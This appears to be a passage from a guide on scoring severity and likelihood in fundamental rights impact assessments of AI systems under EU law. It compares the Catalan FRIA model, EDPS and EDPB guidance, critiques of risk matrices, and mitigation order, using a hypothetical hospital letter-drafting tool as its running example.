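APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, presented a model for the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) to the Parliament of Catalonia in January 2025. *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* (Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) splits severity and likelihood into two variables each, instead of rating each on a single scale. Severity combines the gravity of the harm to a right with the effort people need to overcome that harm. Likelihood combines the probability of harm with exposure, the share of people it could reach.

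| Level | Gravity | Effort to overcome the harm | Probability | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor harm | No real problem, such as time spent correcting information | Unlikely or very unlikely | Few of the people identified |
| Medium | Significant harm | Some difficulty, such as extra costs or stress | May occur | Some of them |
| High | Serious harm | Serious difficulty, such as economic loss or worse health | Likely | Most of them |
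| Very high | Serious or even irreversible harm | Impossible to overcome, such as lasting illness or death | Very likely | Almost all of them |

Separating gravity from effort can be informative. If a system wrongly blocks a disabled person's transport pass, the harm is serious while it lasts, but one phone call may end it. A wrong exam grade may seem less serious at first, but changing it may take the student a year and require a lawyer. The two variables overlap, though, because irreversible harm gets the top level for gravity and usually for effort too. Such harm therefore counts heavily in the model, which is reasonable as long as the assessor is aware of it.

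Mantelero and colleagues use case law on fundamental rights to judge gravity by the intensity of the interference, its consequences and its duration. They score each right separately and do not average the scores, because a small effect on data protection does not offset a large effect on freedom of expression. They prefer four levels to three or five, partly because assessors in doubt tend to choose the middle level, which a four-level scale lacks.

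HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's non-binding 2024 methodology for assessing how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, defines severity by scale, scope and reversibility. Scale is how serious the effect is for those who suffer it, and scope is how many people it reaches. Probability is separate from severity. Gasiola and colleagues cite HUDERIA to support the view that probability is generally secondary when someone interferes with a right.

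The number of people who could be affected is part of severity in HUDERIA and part of likelihood in the Catalan model. The EDPB treats a very large number as a factor that can adjust the result. An assessor who combines these methods may count the same people three times.

The Catalan measure is also relative. It expresses exposure as a share of the people on whom the system might be used, not of the whole population. If software monitors all 200 employees of a firm, exposure is very high. If a national benefits system could wrongly reject 50,000 of 5 million claimants, exposure is low, at 1%, even though 250 times as many people could be harmed. The simplest solution is to record the expected number of people in a separate column and leave it out of both scores until the assessor decides how to use it.

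### Can anyone measure an interference with a right?

Some legal scholars object to scoring harm to fundamental rights at all. Gasiola and colleagues cite Raphaël Gellert, and Karen Yeung with Lee Bygrave, for the argument that measuring the value of a fundamental right may be a contradiction in terms. Yeung and Bygrave understand fundamental rights as moral boundaries on what public and private bodies may do. The relevant question is then whether someone has crossed a boundary. Suppose an employer's software infers from staff calendars who prays during the day. Rating this "severity 2" suggests that it would be acceptable if the software were useful enough or the inferences rare enough, but the employees may have a right that forbids it altogether.

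Interference with rights is also hard to assess in practice. Many rights are intangible, so interfering with them leaves no financial loss or physical injury to measure. The same interference looks different to a court, the person affected and society as a whole. Harms can also spread far from their source, and someone would have to trace them.

The usual reply is that an assessor can rank harms without measuring them. For example, an assessor can judge that publishing a person's medical file is worse than publishing their office phone number without saying how many times worse. According to Gasiola and colleagues, Gianclaudio Malgieri and Cristiana Santos (2025) take roughly this position. Malgieri and Santos question whether risk to fundamental rights can be quantified but accept that an assessor can compare degrees of interference. They say the assessor should consider how the people affected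 perceive the interference, as well as objective parameters and real-life effects.

EU law gives this reply some support. The Court of Justice must determine how serious an interference is before deciding whether it is proportionate, as in *La Quadrature du Net*, on the retention of communications data. Gasiola and colleagues add that a court ranks two rights whenever it decides that one outweighs the other in a case, so many decisions together could show how the court weighs different factors. They read Annex III of the AI Act as the legislature's similar ranking of AI uses.

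In practice such an ordering will have large gaps. Courts decide the cases people bring, each on its own facts, and no judgment compares a missing follow-up appointment with a leaked diagnosis. The ordering also doesn't show how far apart the levels are. The step from level 3 to level 4 may be far bigger than the step from 1 to 2, which matters when anyone does arithmetic with the levels.

The scenario method of Ferrigno and colleagues uses no scores. The assessor decides which right should prevail in each type of conflict, and every conclusion is "defeasible", meaning that new information can overturn it. This produces better reasons than a number alone, but it would be slow for a register with 40 threats. The organisation would also still have to decide which threat to deal with first.

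The objection and the reply can be reconciled. Gasiola and colleagues accept that any harm to the recognised core of a fundamental right outweighs the system's purpose. An assessor can therefore check for such harm before scoring anything, and use ordered levels only for interferences that the law might allow. The assessor should give a sentence of reasons for each level chosen, so that readers can see where they disagree.

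### The limits of money as a unit

Measuring severity in money would solve the problem of distances, because €400 is twice €200. This works reasonably well for lost property or income. For other harms, the best-known recent figure comes from *Bindl v Commission* (2025), in which the EU's General Court ordered the European Commission to pay a man €400 after an unlawful transfer of his personal data to the United States. The data included his IP address, which went to Meta when he used a "Sign in with Facebook" link to register for an event.

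The €400 was the amount the man had asked for, and it compensated him for his uncertainty about what was happening to his data, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the price of an unlawful transfer. A dissident whose IP address reached a hostile government would suffer a different harm. Multiplying €400 by a million users to get €400 million assumes that they all suffered the same damage, which no court has found.

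Measuring harm in money also gives more weight to harm suffered by richer people. If an assessor measures a wrongful rejection by lost salary, rejecting a manager on €90,000 counts three times as much as rejecting a cleaner on €30,000, even though the cleaner may be the one who loses their home. Some of what the AI Act protects, such as freedom of expression or democracy, has no sensible price. In its impact assessment for the Act, the Commission concluded that it could not quantify the impact on fundamental rights, at least not in money. An assessor can still record financial losses in euros, preferably next to the income of those who bear them, and use descriptive levels for everything else.

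### Likelihood of what, for whom and by when

As the job site example showed, a likelihood means little until the assessor has defined the event, the population and the period. Gasiola and colleagues illustrate this with a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain could mean rain at some point on 40% of such days, rain for 40% of the day, or rain over 40% of the area.

Suppose a public chatbot about benefits gives harmful advice in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. Its 50,000 users each have 20 conversations a year, for a total of one million. The chance that a single conversation causes no harm is 0.99999. If the conversations are independent, the chance that none of them causes harm is 0.99999 to the power of one million, or about 0.00005. The chance of at least one harm in a year is therefore about 0.99995.

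| Event | Calculation | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation causes harm | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% |
| A given user suffers harm within a year | 1 − 0.99999^20 | 0.02% |
| At least one user suffers harm on a given day | 1 − 0.99999^2,740 | 2.7% |
| At least one user suffers harm within a year | 1 − 0.99999^1,000,000 | 99.995% |

All four figures describe the same chatbot. On the Catalan scale, the first would be "very unlikely" and the last "very likely". For most purposes the second is the fairest basis for a likelihood score, because it measures the risk each user bears. The assessor should also report the expected number of harms, here 10 a year, because the score for one user would be the same if the chatbot had 50 million users.

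The calculation assumes that harms occur independently, which is often doubtful for software. Suppose a second chatbot normally gives no harmful advice, but has a 10% chance each year of a faulty update that harms 100 people before anyone notices. It also averages 10 harms a year, or 1 in 100,000 conversations, but the chance of any harm in a given year is only 10%. The hospital would need better answers from the first chatbot and a way to detect and reverse bad updates to the second.

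The assessor also has to decide which event the likelihood refers to. For the EDPB, it is the threat materialising, whereas the AI Act's definition of risk refers to the probability of harm. Suppose 40 of the hospital's letters state a wrong dose each year, and pharmacists or patients notice the error in 36 of them. The threat materialises 40 times, but only four patients take the wrong dose. If the assessor scores the severity of a patient taking the wrong dose, the likelihood should be based on those four cases, not all 40. The hospital can do this by defining the event as a wrong dose that nobody corrects.

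People may interpret descriptions such as "may occur" differently, so it helps to attach numbers to the levels. The hospital could define level 1 as fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients a year, level 2 as fewer than 1 in 1,000, level 3 as fewer than 1 in 100, and level 4 as anything higher. Another hospital might choose different limits. Making each limit ten times the previous one suits rough estimates, because a small error will rarely move a risk to another level.

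### Where estimates come from

Mantelero and colleagues estimate likelihood from past cases in comparable situations and from simulations of how people might use the system. For an AI system, the assessor can usually draw on tests, attacks, incident records and expert opinion.

Tests give the most direct evidence about errors, provided that the test cases resemble real use and the results are broken down by group. Suppose the hospital finds 50 omissions in 5,000 test drafts, a rate of 1% (95% confidence interval about 0.7% to 1.3%). Only 100 of these drafts concern patients who speak through an interpreter, and three of those have omissions, a rate of 3% (0.6% to 8.5%). If the hospital writes 2,000 letters a year for these patients, it can expect between 12 and 170 faulty drafts. Testing 1,000 drafts for this group and finding 30 omissions would narrow the interval to between 2% and 4.3%.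 A test set that mirrors the patient population will nearly always contain too few members of a minority, so the hospital should add more.

For attacks, a test can show how often an attempt succeeds. If testers make 200 attempts to extract a former patient's data and four succeed, the success rate is 2%. But an attacker can keep trying, and if attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The hospital must also estimate how likely anyone is to try. If it puts the chance of a determined attacker at 30% a year, the likelihood of a successful extraction that year is about 0.30 × 0.87 = 26%. The assessor should state that the 30% is the weakest part of this calculation.

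The CNIL avoids such percentages by grading how feasible an attack is. In its examples, theft of paper files is negligible if the room has a badge reader and an access code, limited if it has only a badge reader, significant if a visitor only has to pass reception, and maximum if the files are in a public lobby. This works well for theft but not for a model that leaves out appointments, because there is no attacker whose abilities anyone could judge.

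Incident records show what has happened in real use, but they miss harms that nobody noticed or reported. If only one patient in ten notices an omission and complains, six complaints a year correspond to 60 faulty letters. The hospital can estimate this share by checking a random sample of letters that nobody complained about. Public collections of AI incidents are useful for finding types of failure, but they are a poor basis for estimating rates because they rarely record how many times people used a system without trouble.

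Expert judgement fills the remaining gaps, and it is more reliable when structured. The experts should see the same description of the event, write down a range and their reasons separately, and only then compare answers and revise them. Otherwise the others tend to adopt the most senior person's number. Suppose three experts estimate 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The average is about 2%, mostly because of the highest estimate, and the middle estimate is 1%. Either can serve as a central figure, but the record should include the whole range, since a fiftyfold disagreement shows that the group doesn't know the answer. Asking the experts questions with known answers, such as last year's error rate for typed letters, can reveal which of them are overconfident.

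The Catalan project used a version of this process. An internal expert, usually the data protection officer, did the initial analysis and discussed it with a specialist in these assessments. Experts from all the participating organisations then discussed it as a group before the organisation's own experts reviewed it again. Mantelero and colleagues report that experienced people could complete a first round in two or three meetings of three hours each. Politecnico di Torino's *FRIA model* (2025) also describes the effort as limited. Both accounts come from those involved in the project, and the speed of the process isn't evidence that its estimates were right.

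### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Suppose the hospital checks 500 drafts and finds none with another patient's data. The true rate of mix-ups could easily be above zero. If the tool mixed up patients in 1 of every 1,000 drafts, a sample of 500 would still contain no mix-ups about 61% of the time (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61).

If n independent trials produce no event, the 95% upper bound on the event's rate is about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three". The bound is the rate p at which n trials would have only a 5% chance of producing no event, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, the solution is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If a test of 500 drafts finds no mix-ups, the bound is 3/500 = 0.6%. If the true rate were higher, the test would find at least one mix-up more than 95% of the time.

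To bring the bound down to 1 in 1,000, the hospital would have to check 3,000 drafts without finding a mix-up. The drafts must also be typical and independent. Five hundred letters from one careful doctor in one clinic provide much less evidence than 500 that meet those conditions.

A Bayesian analysis instead starts with a "prior", an estimate of which rates are plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After 500 clean drafts, it gives an average estimate of 1/502, or about 0.2%. If a similar tool at another hospital made two mix-ups in 2,000 drafts, the assessor could use that record as the prior. Combining the two sets of drafts gives 2/2,500, or 0.08%. This prior may be the most useful evidence available if the tools are similar enough, but it can make the estimate too low if they aren't.

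The table applies these estimates to the hospital. It assumes 20,000 drafts a year for 10,000 patients, doctors who catch 60% of mix-ups, and a different patient exposed each time.

| Estimate from 500 clean drafts | Rate per draft | Mix-ups a year | Uncaught | Share of patients | Likelihood level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| Prior from a similar tool | 0.08% | 16 | 6 | 0.06% | 2 |
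| Uniform prior | 0.2% | 40 | 16 | 0.16% | 3 |
| Rule of three (upper bound) | 0.6% | 120 | 48 | 0.48% | 3 |

These methods estimate different things, and none of them is wrong. The hospital should report a range, such as "probably about 6 patients a year, and possibly as many as 48", and explain the basis for each figure.

The likelihood of some events can't be estimated by counting trials. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of someone using an AI system to create a bioweapon. A more ordinary case is the hosting company going bankrupt and a buyer misusing the stored dictations. The assessor can divide this scenario into steps. If the chance of bankruptcy is between 1% and 5% a year, and the chance of misuse after a bankruptcy is between 5% and 30%, the likelihood of both is between 0.05% and 1.5% a year. The range is wide, but the assessor can see from it that better information about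 the company's finances would help, as would a duty to delete the dictations sooner.

### How a convenient estimate hides risk

Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers or deployers choose whichever interpretation suits them. This could easily happen with the hospital's table. In its register, the severity of a mix-up is 3, and further measures are required if severity times likelihood is 8 or more. From the same test results, the hospital could choose a likelihood of 2, which gives a score of 6 and allows it to launch, or 3, which gives a score of 9 and does not.

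Treating an unobserved harm as impossible is the worst version, because an organisation can then get a lower risk score by testing less. One that tests 20 drafts is more likely to find nothing than one that tests 2,000. Gasiola and colleagues point out that this gives a provider a reason to limit the data it collects. Using the upper bound reverses the incentive. Twenty clean drafts give a bound of roughly 14% (the rule of three gives 15%, which is slightly too high for so few drafts), while 2,000 give 0.15%, so each further clean test lowers the score.

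An organisation can also understate a risk without any statistics. It can score the risk of one conversation instead of a year of use, average the system's errors for a minority with those for everyone else, or describe the harm as "inconvenience" when some people would lose their homes. Often nobody intends to deceive, but a project team that wants to launch will find the milder description more natural.

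Always using the upper bound would make it hard to set priorities. A small company that can afford only 100 tests would have to report a likelihood of up to 3% for every harm it has never seen, so everything in its register would look dangerous. A reasonable rule is to use the upper bound for severe harms and the central estimate for minor ones, and to record both figures for each.

The organisation should fix this rule, along with the event, the population and the period, before it sees the test results. If it changes any of them later, the record should show the old and new scores, the reason for the change and who approved it.

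## Combining severity and likelihood into a risk level

After estimating each threat's severity and likelihood, the assessor combines the two into a risk level, which determines what the organisation deals with first. The rule for combining them can change these priorities as much as the estimates do.

Three of the risks from the hospital's tool, which serves 10,000 patients a year, differ in both severity and likelihood. About once every two years, an omission leaves a patient without urgent cancer treatment (severity 4, likelihood 1 on the hospital's scale). Six patients a year have their diagnosis disclosed in someone else's letter (severity 3, likelihood 2). And 500 patients a year lose ten minutes on the phone because of a wrong detail (severity 1, likelihood 4).

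### Four rules

The simplest rule mathematically is expected value, which Gasiola and colleagues write as:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here P(E) is the probability of an event E, s(E) is the severity of its harm, and the sum runs over all possible events. The risk counts as high if the total exceeds a threshold. For events that can happen many times a year, the expected number of cases replaces the probability.

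The formula needs severity values whose ratios mean something. The table compares two ways of assigning points to the four severity levels.

| Risk | Patients a year | Severity | Expected risk with points 1, 2, 3, 4 | Expected risk with points 1, 10, 100, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer treatment | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 500 |
| Disclosed diagnosis | 6 | 3 | 18 | 600 |
| Ten minutes on the phone | 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 |

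The phone calls count 250 times as much as the missed cancer treatment if severity is scored from 1 to 4, but the two count equally if the points rise tenfold with each severity level. The result therefore depends on points that nobody has measured. An assessor who doesn't want to choose points can instead report the expected number of patients at each severity level.

A matrix is a table with likelihood on one side, severity on the other and a risk level in each cell. The decision rule is to read off the level where the two ratings meet. Whoever fills in the cells decides how much weight likelihood gets relative to severity.

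Under a severity-first rule, the assessor rates the severity of every risk, sets aside those below a cut-off, and estimates likelihood in detail only for the rest. With a severity cut-off of 3, the hospital would study the missed treatment and the disclosed diagnosis and set aside the phone calls. Under a probability-first rule, the assessor rates likelihood first and assesses severity only for the risks that meet the cut-off. With a cut-off at likelihood 2, the hospital would drop the missed cancer treatment before considering how serious it was. A probability-first rule may suit a live system whose logs make frequencies easy to measure, but it protects people poorly from rare, grave harm.

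Gasiola and colleagues point out that the order of the steps affects which systems count as high-risk. This is true if the assessor applies one cut-off, for either severity or likelihood, and then judges the remaining risks by expected value, because each cut-off removes different risks. If a risk has to pass both cut-offs, the final list is the same in either order, and only the amount of work differs.

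### The matrix in the EDPS guidance

The EDPS guidance of November 2025 gives the formula "Risk = Likelihood x Impact" and says a matrix typically represents it. Its matrix is below, with the levels numbered 1 to 4 and the product added to each cell.

| Likelihood | Very limited (1) | Limited (2) | Significant (3) | Very significant (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (4) | Medium (4) | High (8) | Very high (12) | Very high (16) |
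| High (3) | Low (3) | High (6) | Very high (9) | Very high (12) |
| Low (2) | Low (2) | Medium (4) | High (6) | Very high (8) |
| Unlikely (1) | Low (1) | Low (2) | Medium (3) | Very high (4) |

The matrix doesn't follow the formula. An unlikely harm of very significant severity and a harm of very high likelihood but very limited severity both have a product of 4, but the first is rated "very high" and the second "medium". A harm of very high likelihood and limited severity has a product of 8, yet it ranks below the unlikely harm.

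The matrix has six pairs of cells in which the severity and likelihood levels are swapped, such as 1 and 3 with 3 and 1. In three of the pairs, both cells have the same rating. In the other three, the cell with the higher severity has the higher rating. The matrix therefore gives severity more weight than likelihood instead of multiplying the two levels.

Multiplication could reproduce the matrix if the levels had very different weights. For example, weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8 for likelihood and 1, 4, 12 and 40 for severity put all 16 cells in the right order. Whatever the weights, the ratio between a very significant harm and a limited one must be larger than the ratio between the highest likelihood and the lowest. On the hospital's scale, where each likelihood level is about ten times the previous one, missing cancer treatment would have to count more than 1,000 times as much as an unexpected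 charge. Many people would accept that, but an organisation that adopts the matrix should know it is making this judgement.

The EDPS took the matrix from Barberá's *AI Possible Risks & Mitigations* (2024), a report on software that finds names in text. The EDPS leaves each organisation to analyse and evaluate risks, so the matrix is an optional illustration.

The EDPB explainer to the DPIA template gives likelihood times severity as the standard calculation, but a footnote says that a risk with very severe consequences may be unacceptable "regardless of how rarely the event is expected to occur". The word "may" leaves room for judgement, whereas the EDPS matrix gives every very significant harm the top rating.

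The level stays at "very high" even if the hospital makes missed cancer treatment 1,000 times less likely. A manager who sees only the level might conclude that the money spent on this was wasted, so the register needs to show the likelihood too.

### What is wrong with matrices

The best-known critique of risk matrices is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008). Cox found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. Many very different risks share a cell, and some small risks get a higher rating than large ones.

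Such a reversal can happen, for example, when likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, with boundaries at 0.33 and 0.66 between low, medium and high. A risk with a likelihood and severity of 0.32 each falls in the low-low cell, and the product of the two is about 0.10. A risk with a likelihood of 0.34 and a severity of 0.01 falls in the medium-low cell, but its product is only 0.0034. If the matrix ranks medium-low above low-low, the organisation will deal with the second risk first, even though it is about 30 times smaller.

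Matrices do worst when likely harms tend to be mild and severe harms tend to be rare, as with the hospital's three risks. Suppose a two-by-two matrix divides both likelihood and severity at 0.5, and the two always add up to 0.75. Multiplying them gives between 0.125 and 0.141 for risks in the low-low cell, and less than 0.125 for risks in the two medium cells. The matrix ranks every medium risk above every low one, so it gets all of these comparisons wrong and is less accurate than random guessing.

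Cox also worked out which matrices are at least consistent with multiplication. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains his three conditions:

- Every risk in the top category (red) is larger than every risk in the bottom one (green). Cox calls this "weak consistency".
- A small increase in both likelihood and severity never moves a risk straight from green to red ("between-ness").
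- Cells that contain equally large risks have the same colour, as far as a grid allows this for red and green ("consistent colouring").

Under these conditions, the entire bottom row and left column must be green. The bottom row can't contain red because the lowest likelihood band goes down to zero, so even its most severe cell includes risks that are almost zero and smaller than some risks in the cell with the lowest likelihood and severity. For a four-by-four matrix with three colours, only one pattern is possible: green along the bottom and left, red in the four cells at the top right, and yellow elsewhere.

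A matrix that meets Cox's conditions rates a patient's death as a low risk whenever its likelihood is in the lowest band. The EDPS matrix gives that death the top rating, so it breaks the conditions. Cox's conditions test whether a matrix agrees with the product of severity and likelihood, so an assessor who rejects that product for grave harms can reasonably break them. But printing the product next to the matrix, as the EDPS does, is then misleading.

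Some matrices break the conditions for no apparent reason. JPT, a petroleum industry magazine, reports that a review found inconsistent colouring in the matrices of most papers it examined, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems and recommends giving up matrices altogether. One problem is that level numbers only show order, like places in a race, so multiplying them has no defined meaning. On the hospital's scale, an event at likelihood 4 is about 1,000 times as likely as one at likelihood 1, but multiplying by the level number gives it only four times the weight.

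Adding the level numbers makes more sense if each level on both scales is the same multiple of the previous one. The level numbers then work like logarithms, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities. With addition, the hospital's three risks all score 5, which is close to the result with tenfold points. Krisper describes a car safety standard that adds its ranks in this way.

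Krisper also repeats an example from Cox about fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. A US military matrix would rate the second leak higher because each spill is bigger, even though it spills less fuel per week.

Krisper instead proposes estimating a range for each quantity, simulating many possible years, and showing how likely the total harm is to exceed any given amount. This works well for harm measured in pounds of fuel. Harm to fundamental rights has no such unit for adding up a total, although the hospital could simulate the number of patients at each severity level separately.

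### The case for matrices, and how people use them

Defenders of matrices reply to critics that the main use of a matrix is to structure a discussion, not to calculate risk. To place a risk in a cell, a group must state its views on both likelihood and severity, and that discussion can be more useful than the rating. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* describes the preferred practice as treating the colours as indicators that inform a decision, though organisations often state them as strict rules. *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health* finds nothing inherently wrong with designing one's own matrix if it suits the risk and the assessor applies it consistently and transparently. Cox, a critic of matrices, recommends using them cautiously and with careful explanation rather than banning them.

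This is a good defence of using a matrix in a workshop, but it is less convincing when the organisation uses the rating as a rule for deciding whether a system may launch.

Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested whether matrices help people compare risks. In their first experiment, 1,426 people in the UK saw flood risks in one of three kinds of matrix or in a short text, then answered 18 questions comparing those risks. People shown a standard matrix got an average of 7.6 right, compared with 7.2 for those shown the text, a difference that was not statistically significant.

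Their second experiment, with 1,273 people, compared ways of numbering the levels. Each level stood for a value five times the previous one. People who saw the labels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 averaged 10.4 correct answers, against 7.6 for those who saw 1 to 5. Even the better group got only 58% right. Most participants were not risk professionals, and they compared only one or two risks at a time, so the results may not apply to a data protection officer with 40 risks to compare. The advice is still easy to follow for likelihood, where the hospital could label its levels 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. For severity, readers could mistake such labels for measurements, which nobody has made.

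People may also let severity influence their choice of likelihood level. In *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024) asked 363 weather professionals in Southeast Asia to place warnings on a four-by-four matrix. The scenarios gave the likelihood as a number, but forecasters tended to choose a higher likelihood row when the impact was severe. In the main study, the effect was significant in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines, while a pilot had found the effect in the Philippines but not in Indonesia. When the researchers used the forecasters' own ratings of severity, the effect appeared in all four countries. Experience with matrices made no difference.

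A forecaster may exaggerate the likelihood of severe weather so that people take shelter, but doing the same for a severe harm in a risk register counts severity twice. On the EDPS matrix, raising the likelihood of a significant harm from "low" to "high" raises the risk from "high" to "very high". Setting numerical limits for each likelihood level should help, as should having someone who hasn't seen the severity rating assign the level.

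Colour can also distort decisions. The Winton Centre, a Cambridge group that studies risk communication, found that people prefer measures that move a risk into a different-coloured cell, and that highly numerate people show this bias most. A hospital might pay to move a risk from red to yellow when the same money would prevent more harm if spent on a risk that stays red. The centre recommends leaving out colour when the aim is to inform.

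### Does the AI Act put severity first?

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implies an approach that puts severity first and also weighs harms, benefits and the costs of regulation. If they are right, providers have less freedom to choose a rule than the Act's text suggests.

Their argument begins with the word "combination" in the Act's definition of risk. The word is open enough to allow rules other than multiplication, although they trace the definition to a technical tradition that presupposes calculation, in which multiplication is the normal reading.

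Gasiola and colleagues then argue that expected value cannot explain the prohibitions in Article 5. The Act bans the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions, regardless of how likely harm is in the particular case. Under expected value, an extremely severe but very improbable harm could count as mild. However, the legislature may have judged the harm both severe and likely, and preferred a clear rule to individual assessments, so a ban on a whole class of systems doesn't show that it ignored probability. Article 5 also bans the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Gasiola and colleagues read this likelihood condition as a secondary check after severity, but the provision sets no such order.

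They also cite Annex III as evidence. They read it as a list of uses with severe impacts, from which Article 6(3) exempts systems that turn out to have a low probability of interfering with rights. But the situations in Article 6(3) depend on what a system does, such as performing a narrow procedural task, and not on a measured probability. The criteria for adding uses to Annex III also include harm that has already occurred and concerns about its likelihood, so probability already matters when deciding which uses to list.

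They also draw support from the view that fundamental rights are moral boundaries. Yet they accept that a system that harms the core of a right may move from the prohibited class to the high-risk class if the probability of harm is very low. If a low probability can change the classification, the right works more like a heavily weighted factor than a fixed boundary.

The exceptions to the Act's bans suggest that it balances risks against benefits. For example, it bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons, even though the intrusion may be the same. Gasiola and colleagues infer that a system's risk class depends on four things: the expected risk without regulation, the benefits of the system's purpose, how far regulation would reduce the risk, and what regulation would cost providers, deployers and regulators. On their reading, the system belongs in the lowest risk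 class that keeps the risk acceptable after this balancing.

The legislature weighed other people's interests, but a provider that weighs an AI system's benefits against its risks would be setting its own profits against the rights of strangers. This invites the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues warn about. Benefits therefore belong in the proportionality test, not in the risk level.

The argument accounts for how the Act sorts systems into classes better than for how a provider should rank 40 risks within one high-risk system. None of the provisions it relies on covers such ranking. It does show that a severity-first rule is compatible with the Act, and that a rule that ignores a grave harm because it is rare fits the Act badly.

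An organisation can also give severity priority while still multiplying it by likelihood. *From intra- to extra-uterine*, a design study on life support outside the womb, raised the weight of the highest severity level from 4 to 12 because the team had no historical data and wanted to reduce severe risks in particular. An unlikely event at that level then scores 12, the same as a frequent event one level below. The weight is arbitrary, but readers can see it and disagree with it.

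### Modulating factors

The EDPB's "modulating factors" change how likely or severe a risk is without being its main source. Factors that raise a risk include large numbers of people, vulnerable groups, sensitive data and high exposure to outside attackers.

An assessor can count these factors twice, as with existing controls. Suppose a benefits system could withhold payments for two weeks, and the assessor rates the severity as 3 instead of 2 because many claimants have no savings. At a "low" likelihood, this raises the risk level in the EDPS matrix from "medium" to "high". If the assessor then raises the level to "very high" because claimants are vulnerable, their lack of savings has counted twice.

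To check for double counting, the assessor can score the scenario again as if the factor were absent. If the severity would fall to 2 for people with savings, the first score already includes vulnerability, and the assessor should not adjust for it again. Most modulating factors belong in the likelihood or severity score because, by definition, they affect one or the other. A separate adjustment makes sense mainly for factors the scale leaves out, such as the number of people affected, which is not part of the CNIL's severity scale.

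The number of people at risk adds new information when the organisation compares systems of different sizes, or risks that affect different groups. But if all the risks in a register concern the same 10,000 patients, the expected number of victims is just the likelihood multiplied by 10,000, so raising the level of the risks with the most victims would count likelihood twice. Raising the level of every risk because the system has many users avoids this, but leaves their order largely unchanged.

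The EDPB doesn't specify how far a factor may move a risk level. Without a limit, four factors could raise almost any risk to the top level, so the organisation should cap their combined effect, for example at one level.

### What the written rule should contain

The EDPB asks controllers to record the levels and their meanings, how they measure and prioritise risks, and which levels they accept. They should also link to the source of any established method. This is a good start, but two assessors could follow such a description and still reach different results. The written rule should also include:

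- the complete matrix or formula, including any weights;
- whether the rule multiplies, and a reason for each place where it gives severity or likelihood priority;
- for a screening rule, the cut-off and what happens to the risks below it;
- how to order risks that share a level;
- which modulating factors the assessor may use, how far they can move a risk, and how to check that the scores don't already include them;
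- who may override the result, and the date on which the organisation adopted the rule.

The hospital's present rule multiplies the two levels and requires further measures from a score of 8. Missed cancer treatment scores only 4, so the hospital could launch without doing anything more about it. If it adopted the EDPS matrix instead, it could write:

> We read the risk level from the attached matrix and do not multiply severity by likelihood. Severity 4 always gives "very high", because we do not want a rare death to rank below a frequent inconvenience. Within a level, we order risks by severity and then by likelihood. We use no modulating factors, because our severity scores already include patients' vulnerability and all our risks concern the same patients. We show the expected number of patients next to each level. The medical director may change a level only with written reasons, and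 we keep the original level in the register. We adopted this rule on 1 March 2027, before scoring any risk under it.

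## Choosing mitigations and deciding whether to proceed

Once each risk has a level, the organisation compares that level with its acceptance criterion, the rule that sets which levels of risk it can accept. If the level is not acceptable, the organisation has to treat the risk, score it again and decide whether it may expose people to the remaining risk.

### Avoid, reduce, transfer or accept

The EDPS follows ISO 31000 in listing four risk treatments. The organisation can avoid a risk by giving up the activity that causes it, reduce its likelihood or severity, transfer it to someone else, or accept it. The hospital could avoid the risk of the model memorising psychiatric letters by leaving them out of its training data, but the tool would then probably draft such letters badly.

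Transferring risk shouldn't change the score, because insurance or a promise to pay for a leak leaves patients just as exposed. But some contract terms do lower the risk. If the company must delete dictations after 7 days instead of 30, a thief would find only about a quarter as many. This is risk reduction, so the hospital can credit it in the score once it has evidence of the deletions. Compensation can also help if it reaches the people harmed and money can repair the damage, as with a wrongly withheld benefit payment.

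### Design first, then controls, then information

Article 9(5) of the AI Act puts design changes first, then controls, then information and training for deployers. The hospital's tool sometimes states a dose that the doctor never dictated, for which the three kinds of measure could be:

1. Design: the tool copies doses from the prescription record and never generates them.
2. Control: a separate program blocks any draft whose dose differs from the record.
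3. Information and training: doctors learn that the tool can invent doses and practise spotting them.

*Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2023) compares this order with the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writing safety standards. The guide puts safe design first, then protective devices, then information for users. This order makes sense because a design change works even when nobody is paying attention, whereas a tired doctor may forget a warning.

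The steps are cumulative. On Schuett's reading, a risk can count as acceptable only after the provider has carried out all of them to the required standard. The text published by the European Commission requires design changes "in as far as technically feasible" and controls "where appropriate", but attaches no such condition to information. Because information is the weakest measure and the only unconditional one, a provider could be tempted to do little else.

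A deployer that buys a finished model can't redesign it, but still makes design choices when deciding which records to connect and which functions to switch off.

### Biased training data

The hospital's tool omits follow-up instructions from 3% of drafts for patients who speak through an interpreter, compared with 1% for other patients. The EDPS recommends comparing the training data with the people the system will serve, collecting more data on under-represented groups, and giving their examples more weight during training. These measures lower the likelihood of harm but not its severity, since a patient who misses an appointment because of an omission suffers just as much as before.

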